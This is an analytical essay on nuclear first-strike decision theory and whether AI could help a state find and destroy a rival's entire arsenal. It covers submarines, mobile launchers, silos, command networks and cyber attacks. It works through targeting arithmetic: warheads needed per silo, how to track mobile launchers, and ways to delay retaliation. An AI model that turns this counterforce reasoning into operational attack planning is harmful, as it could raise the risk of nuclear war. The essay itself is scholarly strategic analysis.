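Suppose the leader expects a loss of S if the strike succeeds, F if it fails, and W from not attacking. These losses can include anything the leader cares about, such as deaths, territory or power. S is above zero because even a perfect strike has costs, and W is above zero because waiting may lead to a weaker position or a later war. If the probability of success is p, the expected loss from attacking is:

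*pS + (1 − p)F*

Attacking is the better choice if this is less than W. Rearranging gives the decision rule:

*p > (F − W) / (F − S)*

If F is 100, W is 10 and S is 2, the attack needs a chance of success above 90/98, or about 92 percent. An attack with an 80 percent chance would have an expected loss of 21.6, more than twice the loss from waiting. The units don't matter, because doubling all three losses leaves the fraction unchanged.

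| Loss if the strike fails (F) | Loss from waiting (W) | Loss if the strike succeeds (S) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 99.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 56% |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 99% |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 51% |

If waiting is no worse than a successful strike, no chance of success is high enough to justify attacking. Most leaders in peacetime are probably in this position, which would explain their restraint regardless of how many warheads might survive. But a leader who expects to lose half as much by waiting as by a failed attack needs only slightly better than even odds. A race for AGI matters here mainly because it could raise W, the expected loss from waiting.

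Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, derives the same trade-off for a different kind of decision. He models brinkmanship, a crisis in which the risk of nuclear war keeps rising until one state backs down. A state's resolve, R, is the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. If prevailing is worth w, submitting costs s and disaster costs d, then:

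*R = (w + s) / (w + d)*

A successful strike corresponds to prevailing, and waiting corresponds to submitting. Replacing w with −S, s with W and d with F gives (W − S)/(F − S), which is 8/98 in the first case in the table. So the leader who needs a 92 percent chance of success would tolerate about an eight percent chance of disaster. In Powell's model, disaster comes from events getting out of control, not from a deliberate attack, but the leader faces the same choice between a certain smaller loss and a gamble that risks a much larger one.

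### How many warheads the attacker must stop

Suppose the rival has N warheads, and each has a probability q of arriving and exploding on target. If the warheads' fates are independent, the chance that none arrives is:

*(1 − q)^N*

China has roughly 600 warheads. For a 95 percent chance that none of them arrives, the chance that each one is stopped, 1 − q, has to be the 600th root of 0.95, or 0.99991. Everything that could stop a warhead, including counterforce, attacks on communications, missile defence and the rival's own technical failures, must together stop about 99.99 percent of them.

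A leader who would accept a few explosions has an easier task. The chance that at most k warheads arrive comes from adding up the chances of exactly none, exactly one and so on up to k, each of which the binomial formula gives:

*chance of exactly i arrivals = [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × q^i × (1 − q)^(N − i)*

| Most arrivals the leader would accept | Share to stop, for 95% confidence | Average arrivals at that share | Share to stop, for 50% confidence |
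|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.05 | 99.88% |
| 1 | 99.94% | 0.36 | 99.72% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 2.6 | 99.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 6.2 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 86% | 86 | 83% |

A leader who would accept 100 explosions can let through about 1,700 times as large a share of the warheads as one who would accept none. The top row describes McGeorge Bundy's leader, for whom one bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder. The bottom row is close to McNamara's standard, since McKinzie and colleagues found that 124 large warheads would threaten a quarter of Americans.

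The confidence a leader requires matters much less than the number of explosions the leader would accept. Even a desperate leader who would attack with a 50 percent chance of avoiding every explosion has to stop 99.88 percent of the warheads. For a leader who would accept 100 explosions, lowering the required confidence from 95 percent to 50 percent reduces the share of warheads that must be stopped by only about two percentage points.

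In the earlier hypothetical example, each of 600 warheads had a five percent chance of surviving the first strike and, if it survived, a 36 percent chance of exploding on target. The attacker would have about one chance in 54,000 of avoiding retaliation completely. With the same defences, an attacker who wanted to be 95 percent confident of no explosions would need to destroy 99.98 percent of the arsenal, leaving an average of about a seventh of one warhead. A leader who would accept ten explosions could leave 17 surviving warheads, and one who would accept 100 could leave about 240.

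The required chance of success also rises with the size of the arsenal. Against China's 34 deployed warheads alone, the attacker would need a 99.85 percent chance of stopping each warhead to be 95 percent confident that none arrive. Against Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, the figure is 99.997 percent. Doubling the number of warheads halves the acceptable chance of missing each one.

The decision rule is strict in that it treats one explosion and 50 as the same failure. Suppose instead that a successful strike still brings a loss of 2, that ten explosions would bring the loss to 100, and that each explosion does an equal share of the harm. The leader would then care about the average number of warheads that arrive, and with a W of 10 the attack would be worthwhile if that average was below about 0.8. The attacker would have to stop 99.86 percent of the warheads, rather than the 99.986 percent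 needed for a 92 percent chance that none arrive. But if Bundy was right that even one lost city would be a political catastrophe, the first explosion does far more than a tenth of the harm, and the higher figure is closer to the truth.

### One mistake that saves many warheads

The table leaves out common-cause failures, such as missing a submarine and therefore all the warheads on it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy said one submarine could carry at most about 200 warheads, roughly double a typical American load. He also pointed out that the attacker has to locate every submarine at the same time.

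Suppose an attacker is certain to destroy all of a rival's 600 warheads except the 40 on one submarine, which has a five percent chance of surviving. On average, two warheads survive. Because the 40 survive or sink together, the chance that none survives is 95 percent. If each of the 40 had an independent five percent chance of surviving, the average would still be two, but the chance that none survived would be only 13 percent. Common-cause failure therefore makes a perfect strike much more likely for the same average number of survivors. The attacker has to find a limited number of submarines, trucks and bases rather than succeed hundreds of separate times.

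But common-cause failure also puts a ceiling on the attacker's confidence. The chance of complete success is:

*0.95 × the chance that everything else works*

More accurate missiles and better attacks on silos can bring the second factor close to one, but the overall chance of success can never exceed 95 percent. To reach the 92 percent required in the first decision, everything else together must have about a 97 percent chance of working. If the chance of having missed the submarine were ten percent, the ceiling would be 90 percent, and the attack would be irrational even if everything else were certain to work.

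Missile defence raises the ceiling only if it is extremely good. If the defences stop half of the submarine's warheads and 80 percent of the rest work, 16 explode on average. The chance that none explodes is about one in 750 million, and the chance that at most ten do is under four percent. A leader who would accept ten explosions is therefore hardly better off than one who would accept none, although their requirements differed greatly when warheads survived independently. Only a leader who would accept several dozen explosions could ignore the submarine.

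An attacker could also make more than one mistake of this kind. The political scientist James Fearon discusses several in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The rival might keep buried stocks of weapons that crews could load onto bombers or trucks, or hide weapons on the seabed or even inside the attacker's own country. If four such possibilities each have an independent two percent chance of defeating the strike, the attacker's chance of success is at most 92.2 percent, just above the threshold. A fifth lowers that maximum to 90.4 percent.

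Using AI throughout the operation could create another common cause of failure. If one system combines the data on submarines, trucks and storage sites, an error in that system might let weapons of every type survive. Separate systems would reduce this danger, unless their developers had trained them on the same mistaken intelligence.

### First-strike uncertainty

The decision rule also shows how much doubt a defender has to create about whether a first strike would succeed, which strategists call first-strike uncertainty. In the 92 percent case, a force that would retaliate after just one attack in ten would be enough to deter the attacker, as long as the attacker knew those odds. Avery Goldstein, an American political scientist, developed the argument in *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000), a book about the Chinese, British and French forces. Powell cites the book as a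 notable exception among writings on nuclear proliferation, most of which made little direct use of deterrence theory.

China is the main example. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, an article on Chinese strategy, Wu describes the country's deterrent as a way to keep an attacker from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. He adds that the attacker's uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, and cites the Soviet nuclear threats of 1969 as evidence that it was not. Wu says the superpowers did not begin to believe that China had some ability to retaliate until it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s.

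Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, later modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Chinese retaliation was far from assured in each case, and he concluded that China's criterion for effective deterrence must be very low. This is good evidence of the uncertainty Chinese leaders would accept, but weaker evidence that such a force deters, because neither superpower had much to gain from attacking China in those years. When W is barely above S, the attacker needs to be nearly certain of success, so even a small doubt is enough to stop it. The same doubt might not stop an attacker with much more to lose by waiting.

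The clearest reason for W to rise is a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. RAND analysts studied this problem as first-strike stability, which *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Their method compares how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike.

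Another RAND analyst, Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, set out the comparison as two products. One is the value of going first instead of second, multiplied by the chance that the enemy will attack if the leader waits. The other is the value of avoiding nuclear war altogether, multiplied by the chance that the enemy will not. If peace costs nothing, going first is rational only when:

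*chance of an enemy attack > loss from going first / loss from going second*

If striking first would mean a loss of 80 and striking second a loss of 100, a leader must be more than 80 percent sure that an attack is coming to justify going first. If better counterforce cuts the loss from striking first to 20, anything above 20 percent is enough. A loss of 20 could still mean several ruined cities. Better counterforce can therefore make a first strike tempting in a crisis long before it makes one attractive in peacetime. Davis, writing when both superpowers had huge forces that would survive, thought that going first offered little advantage and that any exchange would be catastrophic. He concluded that a leader should strike only if absolutely certain that the opponent was about to, and he wanted any discussion of that certainty to include examples of historical blunders.

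Kent and colleagues judged the American and Soviet forces of 1988 reasonably stable. They warned that cutting the number of weapons might make them less stable, because stability depended more on the types of forces and how each side based them. A hundred warheads on a few vulnerable submarines in port are easier to destroy than 50 on separate hidden trucks, because a few hits can destroy them all. Kent and Thaler (1990) later found in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide missile defences generally eroded stability if they competed with the other side's offensive weapons. This is probably because defences work better against the weakened retaliation that follows a first strike than against a full attack, so they protect a country more if it strikes first than if it strikes second.

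But an advantage to striking first doesn't always make a crisis dangerous. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable despite such an advantage. Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter on the same class of games, gives a condition for several nuclear superpowers. If there are M of them, a crisis is completely stable when the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than:

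*(M − 1) / M*

With two superpowers, this threshold is one half, probably because two leaders cannot both be right in thinking the other is more likely than not to strike first. At least one therefore has no reason to attack, and the other can work this out. With three superpowers, the threshold rises to two thirds. A leader who needs to be 80 percent sure of war before striking meets both thresholds, while one who needs to be only 60 percent sure meets the threshold for two superpowers but not for three. China's nuclear growth could therefore make crises less predictable even if each country's incentive to strike first stays the same. The leaders in Powell's model are perfectly rational and know what game they are playing, but leaders in a real crisis may both be wrong about each other.

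### An operation nobody can rehearse

The analysis so far assumes that the leader knows the chance of success. Fearon argues that no leader could know it, and that AGI would not change this. A disarming strike is a single, unusual operation, and the opponent will not cooperate with a trial run. An air traffic system is also extremely complex, but its operators can measure how often it fails. A planner of a first strike has only models and simulations, which rest on many assumptions, and would find it very hard to tell whether a better-looking forecast was better or just misleading.

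The operation would also depend on thousands of steps that might fail, involving sensors, software, missiles and their crews. If 5,000 steps must all work and each is 99.99 percent reliable, the strike has a 61 percent chance of success. At 99.999 percent reliability, the chance rises to 95 percent. In the case above, the attacker could rationally strike at 95 percent but not at 61 percent. Yet to show with 95 percent confidence that a single step fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers would need about 30,000 successful trials in a row.

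This example makes the attacker's problem look harder than it is, because planners can send two missiles at one silo or track a truck with several sensors. Fearon accepts that the operation could succeed despite some minor equipment failures. But backups help much less against common-cause failure, in which a single problem makes the backups fail too. If the attacker is wrong about where a submarine is, for example, sending a second missile to the same place doesn't help.

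Engineers can sometimes reliably estimate the probability that a system will work without testing the whole system, by testing its parts and simulating the rest. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, but its laboratories still certify every year that the warheads would work. A planner could likewise fire missiles on a test range and practise following the rival's submarines. The number of submarines is usually public, so a planner could predict where every one of them was for several years and check the predictions as each returned to port. The results would be important evidence of how well the tracking worked. AGI could improve the simulations and run far more of them.

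This reply is right that a leader can learn a good deal from partial tests, especially about submarines and missile accuracy. But the warhead laboratories can check their simulations against more than a thousand past explosions, while there are no past disarming strikes to check a simulation against. To be 95 percent confident that the whole operation would succeed at least 92 percent of the time, a leader would need 36 complete rehearsals without a failure, and even one complete rehearsal would start the war.

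Results from a test range may also not carry over to war. Powell cites a reported requirement that American missile defence be 95 percent effective, with 95 percent confidence, against a small attack. Demonstrating this would take 59 straight successes under realistic conditions. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, thought the system might soon be 80 to 90 percent effective on the test range but would do much worse in actual operation.

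The gap is likely to be wider for a first strike, because the rival can change what the planner has been measuring. In a crisis, submarines leave port and trucks disperse. A commander can choose hiding places at random, so that no study of past behaviour will predict them. The rival can also add decoys, which cost much less than the weapons they imitate. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that, with enough deception, combining the sensor data could become a problem that no computer can solve. That is a strong claim, given that nobody has fully specified the problem. Fearon argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that even if a computer did solve it, the attacker would have no safe way to find out.

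An AI system with a long record of accurate forecasts would be harder to dismiss. If events it gave a 99 percent chance happened 99 percent of the time, a leader would have some reason to believe its estimate of a first strike's chance of success. That record would matter less if most of the forecasts were about things nobody was trying to hide from the system. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani wondered whether a president would accept an AI's claim to know for certain where all of China's weapons were, or would doubt that the system was foolproof.

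Doubt about the system can itself go into the calculation. Suppose it reports a 99 percent chance of success. The leader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its picture of the rival is sound, and that the strike would have only an even chance if it is not. The leader's own estimate should then be:

*0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89*

This is below 92 percent, so the leader should wait. To attack, the leader would have to be about 85 percent sure that the system's picture was accurate, or about 93 percent sure if an error in it would certainly ruin the strike. That is a lot of trust to place in an untested system, but a leader might have it. Fearon's argument therefore shows that a leader would have no reliable number, but it doesn't show that every leader would refuse to act on an unreliable one. He thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis,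 though he rules out neither.

An unknown chance of catastrophe is a good reason not to attack if the leader thinks waiting would do little harm. But a leader who believes an enemy attack is coming has to guess at the consequences of waiting too, so uncertainty is no longer a clear reason for restraint. Davis expected leaders to be inconsistent about such guesses, often dwelling on the worst case when rejecting an option but on the best case when desperate. He also warned that people tend to ignore low-probability events, and an eight percent chance of failure may be low enough for a leader to ignore.

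Davis also thought the way officers present a plan could mislead a leader. Planners usually report the share of the enemy's targets that an attack would destroy, while prudent leaders want to know how many nuclear weapons would be left and what those could do to their own country. A plan that destroys 99 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal looks excellent by the planners' measure, but it leaves six warheads.

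## Whether AI could find and destroy nearly every weapon

In some published models, a first strike destroys all or nearly all of a rival's nuclear force, but mostly when the rival is unready and the attacker knows where its weapons are. AI could help most with finding mobile or hidden weapons. Experts disagree about whether it could find enough of them. Much of that disagreement is about how much time the defender would have, because a defender who sees the danger coming can hide its weapons better.

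### Models of a first strike

The best-known model comes from "The End of MAD?", a 2006 article in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press simulated an American surprise attack on Russia. As Pimpale describes it in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the model assumes that Russia is at a low level of alert. The attacker uses 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points at silos, launcher garrisons, airfields and other military sites, with more warheads for a silo than for an airfield. Submarine missiles hit the garrisons and airfields. More submarine missiles, along with cruise missiles and bombers, begin attacking the silos, and land-based missiles follow a few minutes later. Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and respond, and by then most of their weapons would be destroyed.

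In a companion article in *Foreign Affairs*, they reported that such an attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when they assumed American weapons were 20 percent less accurate, or only 70 percent reliable. In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, Blair and Chen (2006) rejected the idea that the United States had overturned the long nuclear stalemate. Even if the model was right, "a good chance" of destroying every weapon may be well short of the near-certainty that a rational attacker would usually need.

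The United States could not easily launch the same attack today. It has about 1,770 deployed warheads, so it would have to take about 1,100 more out of storage and load them, which would be hard to hide. More accurate missiles might reduce the number needed. The plan also required more submarines at sea than the usual eight or nine. Lieber and Press proposed keeping some out late while their replacements sailed on schedule, so that Russia would notice only a few late returns. Pimpale finds it harder to believe that the Air Force could ready three-quarters of its bombers, and the tankers to refuel them, without Russian satellites detecting it.

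*United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985, republished 2026) suggests that a first-strike advantage can disappear quickly. It surveyed more than 40 models of a nuclear exchange between the superpowers. Their results varied enormously, because nobody knew how accurate or reliable missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch, or whether the victim would launch first. The explosion of one warhead might also destroy the next one arriving, a problem planners call fratricide. Leitenberg concluded that the United States had for many years been able to destroy much of the Soviet force, but had lost most of that advantage from the mid-1970s because the Soviet Union had built more missiles, put several warheads on each and hardened its silos.

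Chinese retaliation was also far from assured in Wu's models of attacks in 1984, 2000 and 2010, long before anyone could have used advanced AI. But in 2010 China had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the continental United States. Its arsenal has grown rapidly since then, and Cheng (2026), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, describes it as becoming substantially more capable. Wu's results are therefore weak evidence about an attack on the force China has now. Cheng also warns that Chinese secrecy makes the arsenal's future hard to predict.

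### Submarines

All these models need an assumption about mobile weapons. The best evidence comes from the Cold War, and it is less comforting for defenders than many people think. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) argues that analysts have repeatedly underestimated American intelligence. In the 1950s, most strategists at RAND thought the United States could not even locate Soviet air bases. But an intelligence project, Wringer, questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and from 1960 the Corona satellites photographed the whole country.

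Analysts then said much the same about submarines, but the US Navy managed to track Soviet ones. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The Navy laid underwater microphones there, using a layer of the ocean in which sound bends back and forth and travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones gave a rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down. American submarines followed Soviet ones so closely that they collided with them at least three times in 1970.

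Longer-range Soviet missiles made this harder, because the submarines could stay near home in shallow, defended waters known as bastions. The US Navy responded by towing microphones behind ships and laying temporary fields of sensors, and it reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could "do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and know where each one was.

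This is good evidence that submarines can be vulnerable, but not that the United States could have sunk all of them at once. Jeremiah claimed only that he could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force, and Long and Green take no position on whether a first strike would have worked. Submarines have also become quieter. Pimpale quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis, even though they were noisier than Russia's.

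AI could improve the search for submarines by combining signals too faint to mean much separately. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy described how a computer might merge data from sonar, intercepted messages, radar satellites that look for wakes, and detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Undersea drones would patrol continuously and follow whatever the other sensors found. Much of this is software, where AI is strongest.

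The sensors still need a signal to detect, however. Microphones are already so sensitive that ocean noise limits them. Active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for an echo, can detect a silent submarine, but only within about 50 to 100 kilometres, and it reveals the searcher. Magnetic signals fade with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine ten times as far away takes a thousand times the sensitivity. In 2017 China developed a magnetic detector with a reported range of six kilometres. If a submarine could be anywhere in ten million square miles of ocean, an attacker would need about 230,000 such detectors, or more than 800 ships with the best active sonar, to cover the whole area at once.

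Satellites cover far more ocean, but their radar detects wakes best when a submarine is shallow or moving fast. Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, can find a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, and China is working on a version that would reach 500. Neither works through sea ice, and clouds block lidar, so an attacker relying on lidar would need clear skies over every submarine at the same time.

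Pimpale also discusses finding submarines by their neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off in huge numbers and that no shielding can stop. Neutrinos pass through detectors almost as easily as through the submarine, so detectors have to be very large. One leading detector in Japan uses 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects might allow far smaller ones, but nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

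An attacker also has to keep track of a submarine after finding it. A one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine up to 2.25 miles away. Twenty minutes after a sighting, a submarine moving at ten knots could be anywhere in an area about three times as large as the bomb covers. After three hours, the area is more than 200 times as large as the bomb covers. Occasional sightings are of little use unless a weapon is already close by. A drone that followed the submarine would solve this problem, but today's drones have limited endurance, and the diesel engines that would give them a long range are noisy.

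Defenders can also make the search harder without very advanced technology. Submarines can go slower and deeper, and decoys can play recordings of submarine noise. Soviet crews used to lead a possible pursuer past friendly ships or sensors, which they called "delousing". In a detailed 2025 study, Tom Stefanick concluded that over the next 20 years new technology would help those hiding missile submarines more than those hunting them.

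Pimpale replies that this may be right if both sides advance together, but wrong if one has a large lead in AI. He accepts that no country can plausibly find all of another's submarines today. He thinks an attacker with a large enough lead could take two to four years to build the network needed to find them, while a redesigned submarine would take five to seven years even with very advanced AI. But this comparison leaves out faster responses by the defender, such as changing patrol routes or sending more submarines to sea.

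The difficulty also depends on who is attacking. China would have to search much more ocean, because American submarines are spread across the Atlantic and Pacific. The United States would have a smaller area to search, but it is full of Chinese ships and sensors. Lieber and Press claimed in 2017 that technology was making nuclear forces more vulnerable. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that they had given no valid technical basis for applying this claim to American submarines.

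### Mobile launchers

The Soviet Union deployed a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985. That July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. According to a declassified history that Long and Green cite, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. That was ambitious for the time, but destroying the same share of China's 132 intercontinental mobile launchers would leave 33 to 66.

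Listening to radio traffic was one way to find the missiles. A launcher usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen, and some of the crews have to talk to each other by radio. Over months or years, intercepted messages and satellite pictures can reveal which roads and launch sites the convoys use. The Pentagon also paid for a stealthy drone that would watch the missiles continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready. How well the rest of the programme worked is still mostly secret.

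Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States and its allies flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed success. Long and Green reply that this was a poor test. The Americans had not studied Iraqi hiding places, and the Scud crews got their orders by telephone line or courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. Most importantly, the pilots had to hit a launcher with a conventional bomb, while a nuclear warhead can miss a truck by a long way and still destroy it. These are good reasons not to treat the Scud hunt as proof that mobile missiles are safe. But a nuclear force could also use telephone lines and couriers if it accepted slower orders and less freedom to move.

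Lieber and Press think that hardened forces have become vulnerable, but even they regard finding mobile ones as a major challenge, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's brief on their 2017 article. AI is well suited to one part of that challenge, searching images for launchers. Satellites and aircraft collect more images than human analysts can examine, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide many pictures for training an AI. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and commercial ones can already detect a moving truck. Pimpale thinks the United States or China could build a network to track trucks across a whole country without any lead in AI. The first American satellites for such a network should launch in 2028.

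Frequent coverage matters because mobile launchers can move between pictures. Radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, and in that time a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could go up to 20 kilometres in any direction. If a warhead destroys launchers within four kilometres, covering a circle of that size would take at least 25 warheads, or about 3,300 for all 132 Chinese launchers. If the attacker knew that each launcher was on one particular road and could not leave it, five warheads per launcher would be enough, or 660 in all. Continuous tracking could reduce that to one or two per launcher.

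Even continuous radar coverage would not make trucks visible everywhere. Pimpale draws on a 2025 study by Thomas MacDonald, now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that discusses how crews could hide from radar. They could drive through mountain valleys that radar covers poorly from the side. They could also put fine metal mesh over roads to block radar, with a layer of fabric on top to block cameras. The defender could jam the satellites or build decoy trucks. Lalwani said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a country could also attack the satellites themselves in a crisis, though this would be provocative.

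Pimpale expects defenders to need only weeks or months to put up mesh and fabric. The attacker might then use lasers to detect exhaust gases coming through the tunnel walls. Defenders could seal and ventilate the tunnels, or run the trucks on electricity. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes this kind of contest as coevolution, in which the missiles and the hunt for them keep adapting to each other.

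Pimpale regards the sealed tunnels as a partial victory for the attacker, because the defender has had to turn a cheap force that used ordinary roads into an expensive one tied to a few places. The tunnels resemble the shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. But the added expense does not stop a surviving launcher from destroying a city. An attacker that cannot locate the trucks within hundreds of miles of tunnel has to attack the whole network, and Pimpale accepts that many trucks would plausibly survive.

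This hiding protects launchers only when they leave their garrisons. Russia and China keep most of theirs there in peacetime, where ordinary satellite pictures are enough to target them. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker's best opportunity is a surprise attack during a calm period. He acknowledges that this opportunity might not last, because a country that began to doubt its submarines would have good reason to keep more launchers on the road.

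### Silos and launch on warning

Silos do not move, so AI has less to add. What matters is whether a warhead lands close enough, and a standard formula gives the chance:

*chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / typical miss)²)*

The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which a warhead would destroy the silo, and the typical miss is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If the lethal radius is one and a half times the typical miss, one warhead has a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo. Hardening the silo enough to halve the lethal radius cuts that chance to 32 percent, which is how Soviet hardening undid much of the American advantage that Leitenberg described. If the attacker instead halves its typical miss, the chance rises to 99.8 percent.

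Lieber and Press think that hardening no longer protects silos, mainly because missiles have become more accurate. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they describe a dramatic improvement in states' ability to disarm an adversary. AI could improve guidance further, but when warheads nearly always land close enough to destroy a silo, more accuracy adds little. The remaining risk for the attacker is that a missile does not work at all.

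China has about 340 silos for intercontinental missiles. Suppose each attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of arriving and working, and always destroys the silo if it does. Two warheads for each silo would leave about 14 silos intact on average. Four would give the attacker only a 58 percent chance of destroying every silo, and five about 90 percent. Five for each silo would take 1,700 warheads, nearly all that the United States has deployed, leaving almost none for garrisons, airfields and ports. An attacker that could see which missiles had failed and replace them within minutes would need far fewer warheads. Better software might provide this ability, which the United States has been working on for decades. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis that found the Air Force could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes.

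The defender may also launch on warning, leaving the silo empty when the warhead lands. To do this, it must detect the attack, choose a response and get the missiles clear, and Pimpale points out that an attacker has to delay only one of these steps. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could reach silos deep inland within ten minutes, and coastal targets in less than five. China's warning system would take three or four of those ten minutes to alert a command centre, leaving about six for everything else. If Lieber and Press are right that leaders need at least 15 minutes, China would lose most of the silos.

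The submarines would first have to get into position undetected, and each additional one would increase the risk of discovery. If the defender found even one and raised its alert level, it would send more of its own submarines to sea and disperse its launchers. Pimpale considers launch on warning the easiest obstacle to overcome and the one that depends least on AI, since the missiles and tactics already exist. He considers coordinating the whole operation in secret, over months and across several armed services, by far the biggest uncertainty.

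An attacker also cannot be sure what the defender would do. American planners seem to have intended to wait for nuclear explosions on American soil before firing land-based missiles, and an official confirmed this policy in 1997. But a 1981 directive called for leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Russia announced in 2024 that it could use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information about a massive attack crossing its border. A country that fears a ten-minute attack could prepare to respond faster, but this would make false alarms more dangerous. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about a minute from calling him to report hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned that the warning was false.

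### Command networks

An attacker who could stop a launch order would not have to destroy every weapon. Orders to submarines are particularly vulnerable because seawater blocks most radio signals. The United States sends these orders on very low frequencies from large stations on land, which would be easy targets, and from aircraft that trail long antennas. Those aircraft have not flown continuously since 1991, so a surprise attack could destroy them on the ground. Even in the air, they transmit at about a ninth of the land stations' power, and Pimpale thinks an attacker could jam their signals.

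Truck-mounted launchers depend on satellites and on radio that nuclear explosions can black out. Silos are harder to cut off because they can receive orders through buried cables, which are much cheaper to lay than to destroy. Pimpale concludes that an attack on communications would probably delay retaliation from submarines and trucks but might do little against silos. Killing the leadership might, by his rough guess, add ten minutes or so to the delay while responsibility passed to someone else, but it would also kill the people who could surrender.

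Cyber attacks could cause similar delays, and there is some precedent. Long and Green describe a claim that American intelligence once found a weakness that would have let the United States stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed it later. An American plan that relied on the weakness could have failed without warning.

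AI has made software flaws much easier to find, as Anthropic's Mythos model showed in 2026. Pimpale thinks such AI could help an attacker confuse or delay a warning system, or make its operators doubt what they see, but probably could not take over the system outright. His caution seems right, because finding a flaw in software that an AI model can read and test is much easier than finding one in a secret military network that may run on old equipment with no internet connection. Malware can reach a disconnected network if someone gets it inside, as happened with Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

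In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy added that the attacker would probably need continuous access to the network, and the longer it stayed, the more likely the defender would be to notice. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it would look like preparation for a first strike. The attacker also could not test its program on the real network. It would have to build a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original.

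The defender can also use AI to look for flaws, and has the advantage of having the actual software. A country well behind in AI might still miss flaws that the leader's models would find, and Pimpale expects Russia to rely on openly available models several years behind the best. The flaws that AI found in 2026 therefore give nuclear states a strong reason to check their command systems urgently, but they do not show that anyone could switch off such a system.

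Delaying retaliation helps an attacker only if the attacker can finish destroying the other side's weapons in the meantime. An extra half hour could be enough to destroy most silos. It would not help against a submarine the attacker had not found, because the crew could still retaliate hours or days later if they had standing instructions or if communications recovered.

### Whether the defender could respond in time

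Pimpale thinks a successful first strike has been out of reach mainly because the satellites, drones and interceptors it requires cost too much. He argues that AI could make them much cheaper, even without discovering new physics, by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. A defender without equally good AI would still pay the old prices, so each new silo or launcher might cost it more than the attacker would pay to overcome it. He expects this to become possible in the mid-2030s, but only for the United States or China.

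Pimpale draws part of his evidence from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on manufacturing and launches. If AI eliminated the first two costs, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. The tenfold reduction he considers possible would also require manufacturing and launch costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. He argues that much of that spending is office work too, and that parts are expensive because their makers have to recover development costs. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for more than $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. A tenfold reduction is possible on this evidence, but it would require changes throughout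 the supply chain.

His own estimates of how long things take suggest that the race is closer than the difference in AI would imply.

| Step | Side | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh tunnels, fabric covers and decoys for mobile launchers | Defender | Weeks to months |
| New surveillance satellites | Attacker | At least one or two years |
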